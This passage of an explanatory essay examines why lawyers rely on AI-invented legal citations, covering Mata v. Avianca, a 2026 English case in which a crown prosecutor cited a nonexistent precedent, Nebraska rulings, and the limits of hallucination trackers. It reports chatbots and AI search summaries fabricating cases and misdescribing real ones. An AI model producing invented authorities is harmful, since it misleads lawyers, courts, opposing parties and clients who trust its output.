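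Charlotin classifies material as fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented. His entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. In the last two categories the case is real, but it either lacks the quoted words or does not support the point it is cited for. For example, the invented *Varghese* decision cites a real case, *In re Rimstat*, for a point about bankruptcy, although *Rimstat* is about penalties for misconduct by lawyers.

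A lawyer who only confirmed that *Rimstat* exists would have missed this error. Catching it requires reading the decision, which takes longer than looking up a citation. A recent amendment to one US state's court rules requires filers to do both, by verifying that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, which describes the amendment, also cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found that specialist legal tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% even though they retrieve real documents before answering.

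### A crown prosecutor's false precedent

An English case from autumn 2026 involved a prosecutor. Police had arrested a boy in April 2024 over an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11, and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) later decided to charge him. His lawyers asked it to reconsider. On 21 April 2026, a senior crown prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution. In her written reasons, she cited a 2024 appeal decision called *R v J* three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later.

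The CPS disclosed the written record on 7 October, shortly before a High Court hearing on whether the prosecution could go ahead. The boy's lawyers then discovered that *R v J* did not exist. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) takes this chronology from the judgment of 29 October.

The prosecutor said in a witness statement that the citation was an error and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a House of Lords decision from 2009. The names are similar, but confusing them would not easily explain why the citation had a 2024 reference from a different court. The boy's lawyers argued that the legal principles she had drawn from the case were not in *JTB* either, and that they were wrong in law.

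The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that it made no difference to the outcome. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, quotes their reasoning that the issue was whether the principles were wrong, whatever source she had given for them. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the barrister's criticisms of the others. The false citation was attached to statements of law that the court accepted, which may have made it harder to notice, since an experienced reader would have had little reason to look up the source of a familiar principle.

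The court did not explain how the citation got into the record. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian understood that an internet search had produced an AI summary containing the fictional case. The CPS told the newspaper that the error arose "from conducting legal research using the internet", which is consistent with that account but does not confirm it. The CPS also said that it does not allow staff to use AI to make legal decisions and requires human checks for accuracy. Earlier in 2026, it had admitted citing AI-generated cases in an extradition appeal.

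### Why people still rely on false citations

Many people hoped that *Mata* would be warning enough. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls expecting the story to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, and calls that expectation naive. In June 2025, a senior English judge warned that lawyers who misuse AI could face contempt proceedings or referral to the police. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce case from March 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck out a lawyer's brief, dismissed the client's appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a case in which ChatGPT's inventions went beyond citations and included police testimony.

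The threat of sanctions gives lawyers a reason to check citations only if they think the citations could be wrong. Schwartz believed that ChatGPT could not make up a case, so a larger fine would not have given him a reason to check, at least until Avianca's lawyers objected. By 2026, few lawyers can have believed this of chatbots in general, though some may still have believed it of a particular tool or search page.

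Time pressure does not explain *Mata* well, though it is a plausible cause. Schwartz had already received an extra month to respond to Avianca, and the lawyers got another week to produce the decisions. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, a time limit did not clearly make people more likely to accept wrong advice either. Time pressure may better explain why lawyers misdescribe real cases, since catching those errors means reading whole decisions. Skipping that work also harms other people. Castel's list includes the opposing side, which pays to expose the deception, and the client, who may lose the chance to make a genuine argument.

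People who represent themselves may make some of these errors because they lack legal training and don't know where to look up a decision or how to tell whether it supports their argument. But Schwartz had practised for about 30 years and knew of free websites where he could enter a citation, and the crown prosecutor was a senior lawyer. Schwartz did lack knowledge of the particular field, which his lawyers described as "completely unfamiliar" to him. Even a full count of lawyers and self-represented people in Charlotin's database would not show how much training matters, because nobody knows how many people in each group use AI.

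Ordinary search engines now often put an AI answer above their results, so people can rely on a model without having chosen to use one. If the Guardian is right, this happened to the crown prosecutor, but that case is a single example with an unconfirmed source. Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz offers some experimental support, since unrequested AI answers discouraged people from saying "I don't know" about as much as requested ones did. A policy that restricts AI tools may do little to stop this kind of reliance, because people may not think of typing a question into a search box as using AI.

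There is stronger evidence that a convincing format misleads people at first. *Varghese* had a docket number, a Federal Reporter citation and the names of three real appeal judges. Schwartz said that such details, along with the long accounts of facts and law, made the cases sound authentic. But *Varghese* begins as a claim over the death of a man called George and turns into a complaint by a man called Anish, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish" and thought that reading the opening passages would have been enough to expose the case as fake.

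The lawyers kept relying on *Varghese* after failing to find it, which the citation's format can't explain. By then they would have had to admit a serious mistake to a judge, and Castel found that they hid what they knew. The format also makes a citation easier to check, because it gives an exact volume and page. The page given for *Varghese* falls within a different case, *J.D. v. Azar*.

*Mata* suggests that each person may also leave the checking to somebody else. LoDuca signed because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years, although he knew that Schwartz had little experience of federal law. The false precedent in the English case also got past a second prosecutor, though it is not known whether the Chief Crown Prosecutor looked at the citations.

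These cases are better evidence of how lawyers come to rely on false citations than of how common each cause is. Lawyers who may be disciplined have a reason to give the court the most forgivable explanation, and Castel rejected part of Schwartz's. To compare the causes, researchers would also need to study lawyers who caught the false citations they received, but those lawyers rarely appear in judgments.

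### What the counts leave out

Counts of court documents with invented citations can't show whether users are becoming more or less careful, because nobody knows how many court documents people write with the help of AI. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and courts find false citations in 500 of them. If lawyers file a million the next year and courts find false citations in 2,000, the number of cases has quadrupled, but the rate has fallen from 0.5% to 0.2%. The counts would also rise if judges and opposing lawyers became better at spotting the errors.

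Errors that nobody detects are missing too. In July 2025, Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" than he had listed. The barrister Matthew Lee, who keeps a British list, says the known cases may be the "tip of the iceberg", because courts leave many lower-level decisions unpublished. Misdescribed cases are probably undercounted more than invented ones, since a quick search won't expose a misdescription.

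Different lists also count different things. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October, including some in which AI use was only suspected. A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one of the 25, which had nothing to do with precedents, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn interviews with a mother into the "most tear-jerking" victim statement it could write.

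An invented citation does not prove that anyone used AI. In *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, a lawyer's brief in a criminal appeal cited two nonexistent cases. The lawyer admitted that she had not checked them properly and could not explain where they came from, but said she had not used generative AI to write that section of the brief. The court removed the citations and the arguments that depended on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not decide where the citations came from, and repeated that lawyers must verify their sources whether or not they use AI.

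A tracker run by the company Axis Intelligence still counted the case among 48 documented incidents of AI failure and named generative AI as the system involved, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026). The entry accurately recorded the lawyer's denial, and the tracker's published rules exclude judgments that do not establish where a false citation came from. The Nebraska court had been more careful even in *Prososki*, where it called the brief only "potentially AI-generated", as Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) reports.

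The lawyer's denial in *State v. Smith* concerns how she wrote the section, so it doesn't prove that AI played no part. She could have copied the citations from another document or a search page without knowing that a model had produced them. But even before chatbots were available, lawyers could cite nonexistent cases by miscopying a reference or trusting someone else's notes.
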